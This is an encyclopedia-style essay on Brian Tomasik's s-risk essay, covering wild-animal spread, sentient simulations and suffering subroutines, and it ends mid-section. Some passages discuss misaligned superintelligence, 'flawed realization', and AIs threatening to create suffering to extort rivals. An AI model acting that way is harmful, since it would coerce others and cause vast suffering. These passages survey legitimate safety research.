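# Brian Tomasik's "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering" and its scenarios

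## How the essay was written, revised and taken up

In the essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), the American researcher Brian Tomasik argues that space colonization by humans, their descendants or their machines would more likely increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values steer the process. Because many people care deeply about humanity's survival and spread, he advises those who share his worry to let these people pursue that goal in exchange for stronger safeguards against future suffering. He would rather see effort go into making a spacefaring future humane if it happens than into making sure it happens.

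Tomasik studied computer science at Swarthmore College and then worked on Bing's search ranking at Microsoft. From 2006 he published essays on his own website, at first under the pseudonym Alan Dawrst; the best known is about the suffering of wild animals. In 2013 he left Microsoft and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, now the Center on Long-Term Risk, which hosts "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering". When the mathematician Olle Häggström joined as an adviser, he relayed the institute's description of its researchers, who "examine how humanity can best reduce suffering in the future", drawing on fields from artificial intelligence to international relations and animal welfare (Häggström (2016), in *Advisor at the Foundational Research Institute*).

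### Background ideas

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's wider term, existential risk, also covers anything that would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. Much of the case for worrying about either rests on the size of the future. In the classic statement of this case, "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) reasoned that every year of delay in colonizing the universe means fewer lives worth living. He concluded that a standard utilitarian, who judges actions by the happiness and suffering that result, should nevertheless care most about safety rather than speed. Safety here means the probability that colonization eventually happens at all.

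Tomasik accepts that the future could contain a vast number of minds, but doubts that it would be good overall. It could also bring about an "s-risk", short for suffering risk, which is now usually defined, following Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. They cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star might support 10^25 minds. If a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would exceed all the suffering from atrocities, abuses and natural causes in Earth's history.

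S-risks and existential risks overlap, but they are not identical. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (s-risks)* classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, because they would curtail humanity's potential. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, who wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), give an example of an s-risk that is not an existential risk. In their example, an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The suffering is astronomical, but there is only one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, so humanity's potential is more or less intact.

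Whether such a future is worth having depends on how one weighs happiness against suffering. In 2012, Tomasik described himself as a negative-leaning utilitarian, someone who counts both but needs a very large amount of pleasure to outweigh intense pain. For example, he said he would want thousands of years of happy life in return for one minute of burning at the stake. Althaus and Gloor turn this into a general test, where H is the happiness one expects the future to contain, S is the suffering one expects, and N is the amount of happiness one requires to offset a unit of suffering. Reducing extinction risk, considered only as a way of making a future more likely, is good by one's own values when H/S is greater than N.

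Tomasik once put H/S at somewhere between 2 and 50 if one uses ordinary people's exchange rates, which he took to be roughly a few days or weeks of good life for a minute of medieval torture. His own rate is tens of thousands of times more demanding, and it swamps a ratio of 50. This is why he could grant that the future looks good by common standards and still regard it as bad by his. (Some of his later writing is stricter again. He has explored a view on which no amount of happiness makes up for suffering so bad that the sufferer would refuse to go on with it for any future reward.)

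However, the essay's main thesis does not depend on any of this, because it concerns only S. Someone who thinks that colonization would produce vast happiness, enough to justify the suffering, can still agree with Tomasik that there would be a great deal of suffering.

### From three scenarios to an essay

The essay began as a reply to Robert Wiblin, who had asked for examples of futures that involve a lot of suffering. Wiblin, like Tomasik, was a participant in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. On 13 December 2011 Tomasik posted three examples on Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians. Humans might spread wild animals to other planets. They might run sentient simulations, which are computer models of creatures detailed enough to have experiences. Or advanced AI might rely on suffering subroutines, component processes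 that suffer while doing useful work. Tomasik credited this last idea to Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term future. He meant the list to jump-start the imagination and did not claim that it covered most of the probability.

A year later he built an argument around it in an introduction dated 6 December 2012. He objected that people working to prevent extinction tend to assume that human values will govern the future if humanity survives. He thought Darwinian competition would more likely favor agents that did not care about those values, unless a singleton (Bostrom's term for a single agent or governing structure able to control civilization's course) kept competition in check. Reducing extinction risk might therefore do harm, he argued, and was in any case unlikely to be the best use of resources. He preferred to work on values, especially concern for wild animals and artificial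 minds. Shulman posted a rebuttal on 8 December. Tomasik replied the same day that most of it did not apply to negative-leaning utilitarians, but he conceded that it had raised his estimate of the probability that the future would be good by more ordinary standards.

The core of the present essay dates from 24 March 2013, when Tomasik added a scenario-by-scenario comparison of how colonization could lower suffering and how it could raise it. He ended the comparison by warning that within a few decades it might be too late to act, and that "tempering enthusiasm for a technological future" had to happen soon or perhaps never.

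In the same month, though, he argued for something milder in a second Felicifia thread. He wrote that he would press a button to prevent post-humans from colonizing the galaxy, but that he did not oppose people trying to prevent catastrophes. He reasoned that most catastrophes would leave survivors, whose poorer and more brutal civilization might colonize space anyway, with worse results.

Tomasik illustrated the point with nuclear war. He scored bad colonization as −1 and good colonization as +1, and gave them probabilities of 70% and 30%, for an expected value of −0.4. He then supposed a 0.004 chance that nuclear winter would halt technology for good, which makes the expected harm of preventing it 0.4 × 0.004 = 0.0016. For the benefit, he multiplied a 0.16 chance of a nuclear war that civilization survives, a 5% improvement in the future from avoiding one, and a 0.2 chance of colonization,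 which gives 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0016. The two cancel, and Tomasik admitted that he had chosen the numbers so that they would. He also seems to have made a mistake by including the 0.2 chance of colonization in the benefit but not in the harm, since a civilization that escapes nuclear winter still has only that chance of colonizing space. With the factor in both places, the benefit of preventing nuclear war is five times the harm on his own figures. On 19 March, however, he added a note that the essay now convinced him less, and that he worried more that work against extinction was causing net suffering in expectation.

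The current text, last updated in July 2019, has the same structure as the thread of 24 March and many of the same sentences. Tomasik mostly cut the most lurid and combative material. The 2011 post described post-humans running simulations of their own ancestors, including torture chambers and death camps. He replaced those with wild animals that die soon after birth. He also cut the explicit suggestion that reducing extinction risk may be bad and a 2013 line about sadists who torture simulated beings. He no longer credits Shulman for suffering subroutines, but thanks him for something else.

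The wording has also become more cautious. In 2011 humans "colonize other planets", and in the current version they "may colonize" them. Subroutines once described as so similar to our own pain programs "that they actually suffer" are now described as similar enough "that we consider them to actually suffer". This second change also reflects Tomasik's view that calling a system conscious means applying a human concept to it, and that no separate fact settles the matter. The "trillions upon trillions" of simulated learning agents are now decillions, and Tomasik adds that they might feel pleasure as well as pain.

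The additions include a passage on simulated warfare, in which AI systems plan for conflict by simulating huge numbers of hypothetical battles in enough detail that the combatants might be sentient. Tomasik also added a section on possible upsides of an intelligent future, such as discoveries that would let people reduce kinds of suffering nobody now recognizes. The largest addition, on cooperation with supporters of colonization, replaced the old ending. In 2013 Tomasik wrote that waiting to learn more was a luxury, but he now says it is plausibly efficient in the Kaldor–Hicks sense, meaning that those who gain from waiting could in principle compensate those who lose. As compensation, he suggests concessions to suffering reducers, his name for people whose main moral aim is to reduce suffering.

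It is unclear exactly when Tomasik changed his mind. Several paragraphs of the cooperation section come almost word for word from text added to the second thread on 18 March 2013, six days before the call in the first thread to temper enthusiasm, so for a while he held both positions at once. *Omelas and Space Colonization* (Tomasik, 2013), dated 26 June, takes its title from Ursula K. Le Guin's story of a joyful city that depends on the misery of one child. In it, Tomasik asks readers who think the city should not exist to reconsider their support for colonization. By 9 April 2015, the date of another version of the main essay, Tomasik (2015) was recommending that people reduce the risks "without opposing others' spacefaring dreams". The essay's header gives October 2013 as its last major update, so he may well have added the cooperation section then, but that is a guess. The reason for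 his change of mind is clearer. Tomasik writes that Shulman urged him to cooperate and that he resisted at first but came to think Shulman was right.

The main estimate changed much less than the advice did. In the second thread of March 2013, Tomasik gave a probability of about 70% that colonization by post-humans would be net bad, other things being equal. On 24 March, in the first thread, he gave about 75% that it would cause more suffering than it reduces. The current text again gives about 70%, but adds that this excludes happiness and any gains from compromise. A five-point difference means little for an estimate of this kind. The change in what is being estimated matters more, because readers may take "net bad" to account for happiness.

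Tomasik asked people how likely colonization was to "cause net suffering", but the phrase proved ambiguous. One classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, put the chance of more suffering than happiness at 1% and the chance of an increase in suffering at 99%. Tomasik then reworded the question to ask whether colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents. The 99% is higher than Tomasik's own figure, apparently because the respondent compared the future with the amount of suffering before colonization, whereas Tomasik also counts suffering that colonists might prevent elsewhere.

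### What later research took from it

Because the essay was revised over a long period, it is cited under 2011, 2013 and 2015. Althaus and Gloor date it to 2013 and give it the plainest acknowledgement, saying in a footnote that Tomasik "essentially coined the term" for suffering risks. The qualifier "essentially" is needed because "s-risk" does not appear in the essay, so the term must come from its title. They also refer readers to the essay for an overview of how the future could come to contain vast suffering. Their practical advice, which is close to his, is to improve the quality of the future and cooperate with people who want to secure its existence.

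While Tomasik asks whether colonization would raise or lower suffering on balance, Althaus and Gloor ask whether a class of very bad outcomes deserves more attention than it gets, and an optimist could say yes. They agree that expected happiness exceeds expected suffering if the two are weighed equally, and object only to the more extreme ratios, such as the million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them. They argue that people neglect these outcomes partly because the outcomes are unpleasant to think about and partly because discussion of AI has tended to focus only on utopia or extinction.

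They argue that the risk should be taken seriously because many different routes lead to it, so the chance of at least one may be fairly high even if each is improbable. For example, ten independent routes at 5% each would give a 40% chance of at least one. But they don't estimate the probability of any route, and the routes they describe are far from independent, since most of them require that digital minds can suffer.

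They have since revised their definition as well. At first they defined s-risks, much as Sotala and Gloor later did, by comparison with all suffering on Earth so far. The phrase "astronomical quantities of suffering" remains in the abstract that survives under Althaus (2019). The current version uses "cosmically significant amounts", where significance is relative to the future suffering that people can expect to influence. This threshold is higher, because a few planets full of wild animals might contain more suffering than all of Earth's past but very little compared with what a civilization of digital minds could contain.

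The essay's influence is harder to trace in Sotala and Gloor's paper, which appeared in the journal *Informatica*. They cite Tomasik's article on wild animals and a later piece of his on suffering subroutines, but not this essay. So the subroutine idea, which Tomasik got from Shulman, reached them through the later piece.

Tomasik organizes his scenarios by what does the suffering, whereas Sotala and Gloor organize theirs around superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. They treat it as both a possible source of s-risks and a possible defense against them. A well-designed superintelligence could form a singleton and prevent cruelty or ruthless economic competition from causing vast suffering in the future. A badly designed one could create suffering subroutines, or simulate sentient beings for research and then destroy them. It could also pursue goals that are nearly right,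 a case called "flawed realization" that has no counterpart among Tomasik's scenarios. Sotala and Gloor think that a small error in a plan for utopia could lead to far more suffering than an AI with completely alien goals would cause.

They also distinguish outcomes that Tomasik combines in a single total. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population suffers terribly, enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, predominantly unhappy lives outnumber predominantly happy ones at some point in time. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, predominantly unhappy lives are the majority among everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian might accept either of the first two if it came with a greater number of happy lives, but would never accept the third. The distinction supports their larger argument that preventing s-risks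 is in the interest of nearly every value system, not only of suffering reducers. They therefore favor general work on aligning AI with human values, as well as fail-safes such as a modest fallback goal that takes over if the main one fails certain safety checks.

Tobias Baumann's 2018 typology, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* adopts, sorts s-risks by cause instead. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other aim, agential ones are intentional, and natural ones happen without anyone's intervention, as when animals suffer on planets that no civilization has touched. All three of Tomasik's 2011 scenarios fall under "incidental". Natural suffering enters his essay mainly as something that colonists might relieve. Sadism, which he cut, reappears under "agential", now with a psychological literature behind it. The guide raises the concern that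 sadistic and psychopathic traits tend to go together with manipulativeness, and so perhaps with success at gaining power. The guide lists Tomasik's essay in its bibliography but never cites it in the text, so the fit between them is evidence of shared ideas rather than direct borrowing.

Most of this work studies AI and treats colonization as background, but colonization has recently become a topic of study again. *The Case Against The Stars*, a book from a research internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, which Tomasik advises, surveys the s-risks of settling other star systems. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*, compares astronomical suffering with extinction and with the failure to create positive value, partly because measures against one may worsen another.

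Later work departs most from the essay in its treatment of conflict. Tomasik gives conflict no heading. He mentions war as something an AI might simulate, and remarks in passing that more competitors for the same region of space could be dangerous. Althaus and Gloor added that a ruthless faction might threaten to create suffering to extort concessions from a compassionate one. Conflict between AI systems has since become a focus of technical research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which borrows reasoning from the study of war. Two AIs with different goals would both do better to settle than to fight, but they may fail to settle because each has information the other lacks or because they disagree about what division is fair. One may then carry out a threat that neither wanted carried out.

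Researchers have therefore looked for bargaining procedures that AIs would have reason to adopt, and for ways to make threats less destructive. One proposal, the surrogate goal, is to train an AI to care about some harmless extra thing, so that anyone who threatens it will target that instead of what really matters.

Conflict also complicates Tomasik's preferred remedy, which is more concern for suffering among those in charge. That concern would reduce the suffering in his three scenarios, which comes from indifference, but it also makes threats to cause suffering effective as extortion. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem about their own fallback goals. If an AI's fallback goal were to reduce suffering, rival superintelligences could have an incentive to create suffering to coerce it.

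## Spreading wild animals to other planets

In Tomasik's first scenario, people take Earth's wildlife with them to other planets or send it to places they cannot reach themselves. Whether this would be a disaster depends on how well wild animals live, and many people who have studied the question think most of these animals live badly.

### The premise about wild animals

The argument starts from the number of young that animals have. Biologists call a species r-selected if it produces many offspring, each with a small chance of surviving. In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) gives the examples of trout, which lay 200 to 6,000 eggs in a breeding season, and bullfrogs, which lay 6,000 to 20,000. If a bullfrog population is stable, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed, so more than 99.9% of the young starve, fall ill or get eaten before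 they can breed. Since such young far outnumber adults, the typical wild animal may live only a short time and experience little besides dying.

There are several reasons to doubt this. Many of the young die before they can feel anything, as Sivula acknowledges, and nobody knows how much a tadpole feels. People also disagree about whether the pleasures of the few survivors can make up for the deaths of their siblings. *Wild animal welfare in the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, slightly overstates the case by giving the impression that informed people think either that suffering predominates in nature or that the matter is unclear. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a 2025 draft paper, cites several writers who lend some support to the opposite view, including the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, though it finds their arguments weak.

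Tomasik's main claim can be true whichever side of this dispute is right, because it concerns only total suffering, which a new planet full of animals increases as long as they suffer at all.

### Terraforming and directed panspermia

Tomasik (2014), in *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, describes terraforming as one of two ways to bring wildlife to a lifeless planet. Terraforming means changing the planet's atmosphere, chemistry and climate until Earth's organisms can live there, starting with hardy microbes and moving on to plants and perhaps animals. He cites Martyn Fogg, who writes on terraforming and considers animal life on Mars a distant possibility. The early stages would be useful much sooner, because a thicker atmosphere would block cosmic rays, make flight easier and reduce the need for pressure suits. Settlers with no interest in wildlife would therefore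 still have practical reasons to begin.

Directed panspermia means sending microbes to lifeless worlds and letting them evolve. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel proposed in 1973 that another civilization might have started life on Earth this way. They calculated that a rocket traveling at 0.1% of the speed of light could reach its destination within 100 million years, and suggested sending a mix of microbes so that some would suit the conditions there. They thought humanity should wait until it knew more about life elsewhere, but their ethical concern was mainly for organisms already living on the target planet. They seemed to favor the project if Earth had the only life in the galaxy.

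In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) write that humans could soon attempt to seed other planets with life. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, they propose a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores, with a simple heat-driven opening mechanism and no electronics. In *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos*, a popular summary of the work, Sandberg expects that small nations and wealthy individuals will soon be able to afford such a mission.

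However, seeding a planet with microbes would lead to suffering only if the microbes arrived, survived and evolved into sentient beings, and if nobody settled or dismantled the planet in the meantime. Seeding also makes no difference if life would have arisen there anyway, or if someone else would have brought it. Soryl and Sandberg suggest that genetic modification could speed up evolution about a thousandfold. Evolution would then take a few million years instead of a few billion, which is still a long time for a spacefaring civilization to leave a habitable planet alone.

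*Wild animal welfare in the far future* includes a very rough model of how much is at stake in several of these scenarios. Terraforming has by far the most at stake, followed by deliberate seeding, because colonists could eventually transform a significant share of the galaxy's roughly 300 million habitable planets. The model leaves out artificial space habitats stocked with animals, which Tomasik doesn't discuss either. The asteroid Ceres alone could supply enough material to build habitats with more than a hundred times Earth's land area. Such habitats might hold many more people than terraformed planets, though people would have less need to fill them with wildlife and could manage the animals more closely.

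### Cosmic rescue missions

Colonists might also relieve suffering in the wild. David Pearce, who advocates using biotechnology to abolish suffering, coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to help animals on other planets. Tomasik likes the idea but doubts that it would offset the spread of Earth's wildlife. Nobody has found life beyond Earth, and any that exists may be bacteria, plants, or intelligent creatures without the kind of emotions he cares about. He does think it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to be conscious, since consciousness seems useful for planning. He also doubts that people would support the missions. Environmentalists would want to leave alien habitats alone, and others would not want to use the energy unless they planned to mine the planet anyway.

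Spreading life faces fewer obstacles than intervening in alien ecosystems. Earth's animals are known to be sentient, and a capsule of microbes is much easier to build than a probe that can make an alien ecosystem humane or even destroy it. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* adds that a rescue craft might need advanced AI to work out what the animals needed. A civilization with that technology would probably rather turn the planet into computers or prepare it for settlement.

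The comparison also depends on what fraction of habitable planets already have life, which is unknown. Tomasik suggests that appreciably more planets may be able to support life than already have it. He cites the Drake equation, a formula for estimating the number of civilizations in the galaxy, which includes the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. The smaller this fraction is, the fewer animals there may be to rescue and the more empty planets there are to seed. Finding life on several nearby planets would weaken this part of his case considerably, although people might still refuse to help any animals there.

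Tomasik estimates that colonization has about a 70% chance of increasing suffering, and this comparison is only part of his reasoning. Even if every planet had suffering animals and humanity tried to help them all, he expects that computers powered by starlight would create more suffering than humanity relieved.

### Timing and resources

Tomasik himself says terraforming may never become important. He notes estimates that it would take at least thousands of years, whereas he expects human-level digital intelligence to take a few hundred at most, and digital minds do not need a breathable atmosphere. AI progress up to late 2026 strengthens this argument, because human-level digital intelligence now looks much more likely to arrive within years or decades than to take centuries. Drescher (2026), in *Welfare Biology and AI*, raises the possibility that superintelligence will make the usual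 questions about wild animals moot.

But the discount assumes that terraforming would stay slow. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* quotes a range of 50 years to 100 million years for terraforming, and suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could speed it up. The values of whoever controls the AGI would then matter more than which technology came first. Panspermia also avoids the discount, because people could launch microbes before anyone builds AGI. But an AGI built after the launch would still have millions of years to reach the planet and put it to other uses before any animals evolved.

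An AI friendly to humans may not be safer than a rogue one in this respect. In the *AGI & Animals Symposium*, an online discussion hosted by Tremlett (2026), a participant named Jo tentatively guessed that a rogue AGI would have at most a 0.1% chance of spreading animals to other planets, and that a human-friendly one would be at least ten times as likely to terraform, since humans like nature. Tremlett replied that terraforming might require the most capable systems, which may also be the hardest to align, so most worlds with a terraforming AI could be worlds where alignment had failed.

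Even a civilization that could terraform planets would spread wildlife only if it preferred wildlife to the other things it could make from the same resources. People with a galaxy at their disposal would presumably want good lives for themselves, their families and their descendants. A planet is a wasteful way to provide them, because nearly all of its mass lies beneath a thin layer of life. People value nature, but over the past two centuries they have converted much wild land to other uses. Wild-animal suffering could therefore outweigh everything else in the future only if people spent a large share of their resources on nature at the expense of things they wanted more. Nature also produces suffering only incidentally, whereas people would deliberately aim for happiness, so a given amount of resources should do more good when used by people than it would do harm as wilderness.

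This is a good reason to doubt that wild animals will make up most future minds, but a weaker reason to doubt that there will be a vast number of wild animals. One-thousandth of the galaxy's habitable planets is 300,000 planets. If wildlife on each suffered as much as wildlife on Earth has, the total would be 300,000 times the wild-animal suffering in Earth's history. The claim that happiness would outweigh this suffering also assumes that a moderate amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, which Tomasik rejects.

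The objection also treats nature as one good among many, but some people regard spreading it as a duty. An epigraph to Tomasik's essay quotes Marshall Savage, who wrote in a 1994 book on colonizing the galaxy that refusing to spread life would be "a crime of unutterable magnitude". Michael Mautner, a longtime advocate of panspermia, has proposed maximizing the total mass of living things multiplied by how long they exist, measured in kilogram-years. He argues partly from the fact that organisms strive to survive and reproduce, which he treats as revealing the purpose of life. Tomasik replies that what living things collectively do is a separate question from what people should aim for. Still, someone who accepts Mautner's view won't give up wildlife for comfort, because they want to use the resources to support living things.

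It may not take many such people. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* points out that a civilization that valued wildlife only slightly might still spread it to planets too remote for any other use. The post also raises the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and the most enthusiastic may go ahead even though almost everyone else objects. The resource objection is therefore weakest against panspermia, which could cost very little, and much stronger against terraforming, which would probably require a long effort by a whole society.

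### The ethics of seeding life

Panspermia offers so little to humans that its supporters have to defend it mostly on other grounds. Sivula argues that if it is better for life to exist than not, humanity has a duty, other things being equal, to seed other solar systems. Earth will remain habitable for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, while some red dwarf stars can shine for trillions. Life may also be rare, and a catastrophe could destroy the only species on Earth able to spread it. To support the assumption that life is better than no life, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that all life on Earth will end after her death and that she could save some of it with a fair amount of effort. Sivula thinks most people would say that she does wrong if she doesn't try, although her choice harms no other human.

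Sivula adds that, other things being equal, someone who is unsure whether extra life has value should still lean toward seeding, because no reasonable view counts extra life as bad in itself. But other things are not equal if that life suffers, and the worst outcome is far worse than wasted money. Sivula concludes that humanity should not seed planets until research shows whether suffering would predominate there and whether anyone could prevent it. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, again argues for caution because seeding could turn out extremely good or extremely bad.

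Gary O'Brien is more confident that it would be bad. In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2021), he argues that suffering on Earth results from general features of natural selection, so we should expect it to prevail on a seeded planet too. He also argues that those who create sentient beings have duties to them, which people who launch microbes and leave the rest to evolution cannot fulfill. This second argument doesn't depend on the balance of pleasure and suffering, but it assumes that people who send microbes are responsible for the animals that evolve from them, perhaps billions of years later, roughly as parents are responsible for their children.

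*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* assumes only that a copy of Earth's biosphere would bring substantial suffering with it. On this account, evolution favors pain because it steers animals away from injury and predators, and there is some evidence that punishment guides behavior more effectively than reward. Even an ecosystem nothing like Earth's would therefore probably contain suffering.

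The draft then considers possible replies from defenders of seeding. One is that anyone who opposes creating wild animals should also want to exterminate those on Earth. That doesn't follow, because one can condemn people who conceive a child they intend to abandon without wanting to kill orphans. Another is that nature contains more pleasure than suffering. The draft answers that the evidence for this is weak, and that a surplus of pleasure wouldn't be enough to justify an act so hard to undo. A third is that life or ecosystems have value of their own. The draft responds that such value has nothing to do with how life feels to the animals, so it can't show that creating them is in their interest. That is true, but it won't persuade someone like Mautner, who wants to spread life for its own sake. The draft leaves open whether benefits to humanity could justify the harm.

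It also says that earlier critics, including O'Brien, based their core arguments on the stronger claim that suffering exceeds pleasure in nature. This understates the strength of O'Brien's case, because O'Brien's argument from the duties of creators does not need that claim.

Concern for animals can also lead people to support spreading life to other planets. *A longtermist case for directed panspermia* argues that if it would be permissible to send biological material that would grow into human beings on a habitable planet, then people who reject discrimination between species should also be willing to send material that would develop into other morally important beings. But it matters what happens to these beings on arrival, since few people would approve of sending human embryos to a planet where nearly all of them would starve in infancy.

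Soryl and Sandberg's argument requires the least agreement about values. Sandberg explains that one of them leans toward biocentrism, the view that life is valuable in itself, and the other toward welfarism, the view that only the well-being of sentient creatures matters, but they agree on a temporary moratorium. They base their case on uncertainty about ethics and outcomes, the risk that seeding would be irreversible, and the lack of global coordination over space technology.

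A moratorium has a drawback for anyone who wants more life, because the expansion of the universe keeps putting galaxies out of reach. According to Centauri Dreams, Soryl and Sandberg calculate that three galaxies are lost this way each year, along with about a billion potentially habitable planets. If billions of galaxies are still within reach, a century of delay would lose less than a millionth of them. The risk of extinction is a much stronger reason to hurry. Sivula cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that humanity has a one in six chance of not surviving the next century. By that estimate, the same delay would lose about a sixth of the opportunity.

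A moratorium might also not work. According to Centauri Dreams, worries about animals in the remote future probably wouldn't stop anyone who was serious about seeding planets. *Wild animal welfare in the far future* suggests extending the international law against contaminating other planets to cover those outside the solar system, although states don't enforce that law well even now. The post also cautions that warning people about seeding planets might inspire some of them to try it.

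## Simulated minds and suffering subroutines

A spacefaring civilization could turn almost any planet into computers, including planets that couldn't support wildlife. Tomasik's other two scenarios, sentient simulations and suffering subroutines, concern the minds that might exist inside those computers. Simulations would be deliberate models of creatures, whereas subroutines would be by-products of some other task. The distinction isn't sharp, since the same artificial creature could be a psychologist's model or a component of an industrial process.

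### Sentient simulations

Tomasik gives several reasons why an advanced civilization might simulate minds. A superintelligence could simulate evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what kinds of aliens to expect. Scientists could explore the range of possible minds by simulating organisms that never existed. People might also simulate nature for its beauty, or keep simulated pets. An accurate simulation of nature would include all the young animals that die soon after birth.

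Some of these uses would be easier to make humane than others. Someone simulating a forest for its beauty could leave out starving young animals, or model the animals too crudely for them to feel much. A scientist simulating how predators shape the behavior of their prey would have less freedom, because removing the pain might change the result.

Planning for war is another motive for simulating minds. Many game-playing programs choose their moves by Monte Carlo tree search. From the current position, the program picks a promising move, plays on with quick or random moves, and records who wins. It repeats this thousands of times, more often trying the moves that have done well. The strategy game *Total War: Rome II* uses this method, but the actions it simulates are very primitive. An AI preparing for a real war would need to predict whether frightened or wounded opponents would fight on,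 surrender or flee. Tomasik thinks that accuracy would require fine-grained simulations of the fighting, which could therefore contain combatants who suffer. A search that played out a million battles could create such combatants in every one, even if no war followed.

Detailed simulation takes a lot of computation, though, so planners avoid it where they can. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a neural network to estimate who was winning instead of playing its simulated games out to the end. Tomasik expects something better to replace Monte Carlo tree search but doubts that planning will ever do without some kind of simulation. He may be right, but a model can predict when an army will collapse without reproducing any soldier's fear.

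Tomasik also suggests that humanity's descendants might simulate more sufferers than aliens would, because they would tend to model minds like their own. But he thinks humans are probably kinder than the average civilization, partly because of parental instincts and trade, and might persuade aliens to run their simulations more humanely. He doesn't estimate which effect is larger. The first effect depends on his view that suffering is whatever resembles human suffering closely enough for people to call it that, so minds modeled on humans will naturally contain more of it. If suffering is instead a fact that doesn't depend on what people call it, alien simulations might contain just as much, and humans might fail to recognize it.

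The most direct route to a sentient simulation is brain emulation, which reproduces a particular brain in software. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, meaningful progress is still limited to small organisms. Researchers have mapped the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, and models based on the map have predicted how its circuits control feeding and grooming. Models of young zebrafish reproduce some of their eye movements and responses to moving scenes. Work on whole mouse and human brains remains at the proof-of-concept stage. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) notes that researchers took years to begin to succeed in simulating a nematode worm, which has only 302 neurons, but that AI could speed up the work by adding research labor. These results don't show that an emulated fly would feel anything, because a model can predict grooming without reproducing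 everything that might matter to the fly's experience.

### Suffering subroutines

Tomasik's main candidates for suffering subroutines are reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. A simulated mouse learning its way through a maze might gain a point when it finds the goal, lose a point when it runs into a wall and lose a tenth of a point for every other move. After each action, the program compares what happened with what it expected:

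δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, V(s) is the future reward the program predicted from its old position, and V(s′) is what it predicts from its new one. The factor γ, for example 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. If δ is negative, the action turned out worse than predicted and the program becomes less likely to repeat it, much as an animal learns to avoid something that burned it.

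Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, notes that dopamine bursts in the midbrain closely match δ, the prediction error that reinforcement-learning programs use to learn. He argues that sentience comes in degrees and that these programs share some of the operations that matter to an animal's welfare, so even present ones deserve a very small amount of moral concern. He guesses that, per learning update, a fruit fly matters thousands of times as much as such a program. But a computer can make thousands of updates in the time a fly makes one, so the learning programs on a graduate student's laptop might matter about as much as one insect. Since the world contains around 10^19 insects, he considers the programs' welfare a low priority for now.

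The analogy between brains and these programs works better for learning than for pain. Tomasik notes that once an animal has learned that a cue predicts food, its dopamine rises at the cue, although most of the pleasure comes from eating. The best-established parallel therefore involves a dopamine signal that is neither pleasure nor pain.

A program that receives negative rewards isn't necessarily suffering. Suppose a program runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and never receives a reward above zero. Adding a large constant c to every reward makes them all positive, but it raises the total by Tc whatever the program does, so the best course of action stays the same. It would be absurd if this made a miserable program happy. Tomasik considers whether pain consists of avoiding things and pleasure of seeking them. But a program that balances a pole could be seeking a balanced pole or avoiding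 a fallen one, and he leaves the question open.

Even if such programs suffer, a civilization might replace them with ones that suffer less. Tomasik worries that people would put profit and power ahead of compassion, since anyone who accepted a less efficient program could lose to rivals who didn't. When he first described the scenario, he cited Shulman's remark that humane motives could prevent it if there were no competition.

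Competition might also arise inside a single AI. In *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), Tomasik argues with an imaginary skeptic named Alice. She expects an AI's components to cooperate because they all serve the same goal. He replies that an AI studying physics might set up rival research teams and give more computing power to those with better results. He also cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett's hypothesis that the brain relies on competition among its parts.

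But competition doesn't require misery, since the AI could reward each discovery with pleasure instead of keeping its teams in discomfort and rewarding them with temporary relief. If both designs worked about equally well, a little concern for welfare would be enough to favor the first. Tomasik also grants that subroutines would presumably enjoy working hard. Humans evolved to dislike exertion because it uses energy, whereas a designer would make a program want to do exactly its task. More sophisticated subroutines might still find wasted effort mildly unpleasant. In response to the dialogue, Shulman said there could be happy subroutines too, and preferred the name "sentient subroutines". These points make it more plausible that such processes would cause some suffering than that they would mostly be miserable.

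In *What Are Suffering Subroutines?*, an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik extends the question to much simpler processes. An algorithm that looks for the shortest route through a network might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or unhappy because it spends nearly all its running time without having found the route. He sees no clear way to decide. He also suggests that the brains of blissful simulated people could contain suffering parts that the people never noticed, such as impulses that failed to gain control of their behavior.

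Tomasik isn't sure that such simple processes matter a lot. If they do, the total amount of computation may predict future suffering better than how humanely a civilization treats its more advanced minds. His advice to make the future more humane would then achieve much less, because he thinks nobody could eliminate this kind of suffering without giving up computation altogether.

### Whether computation can suffer

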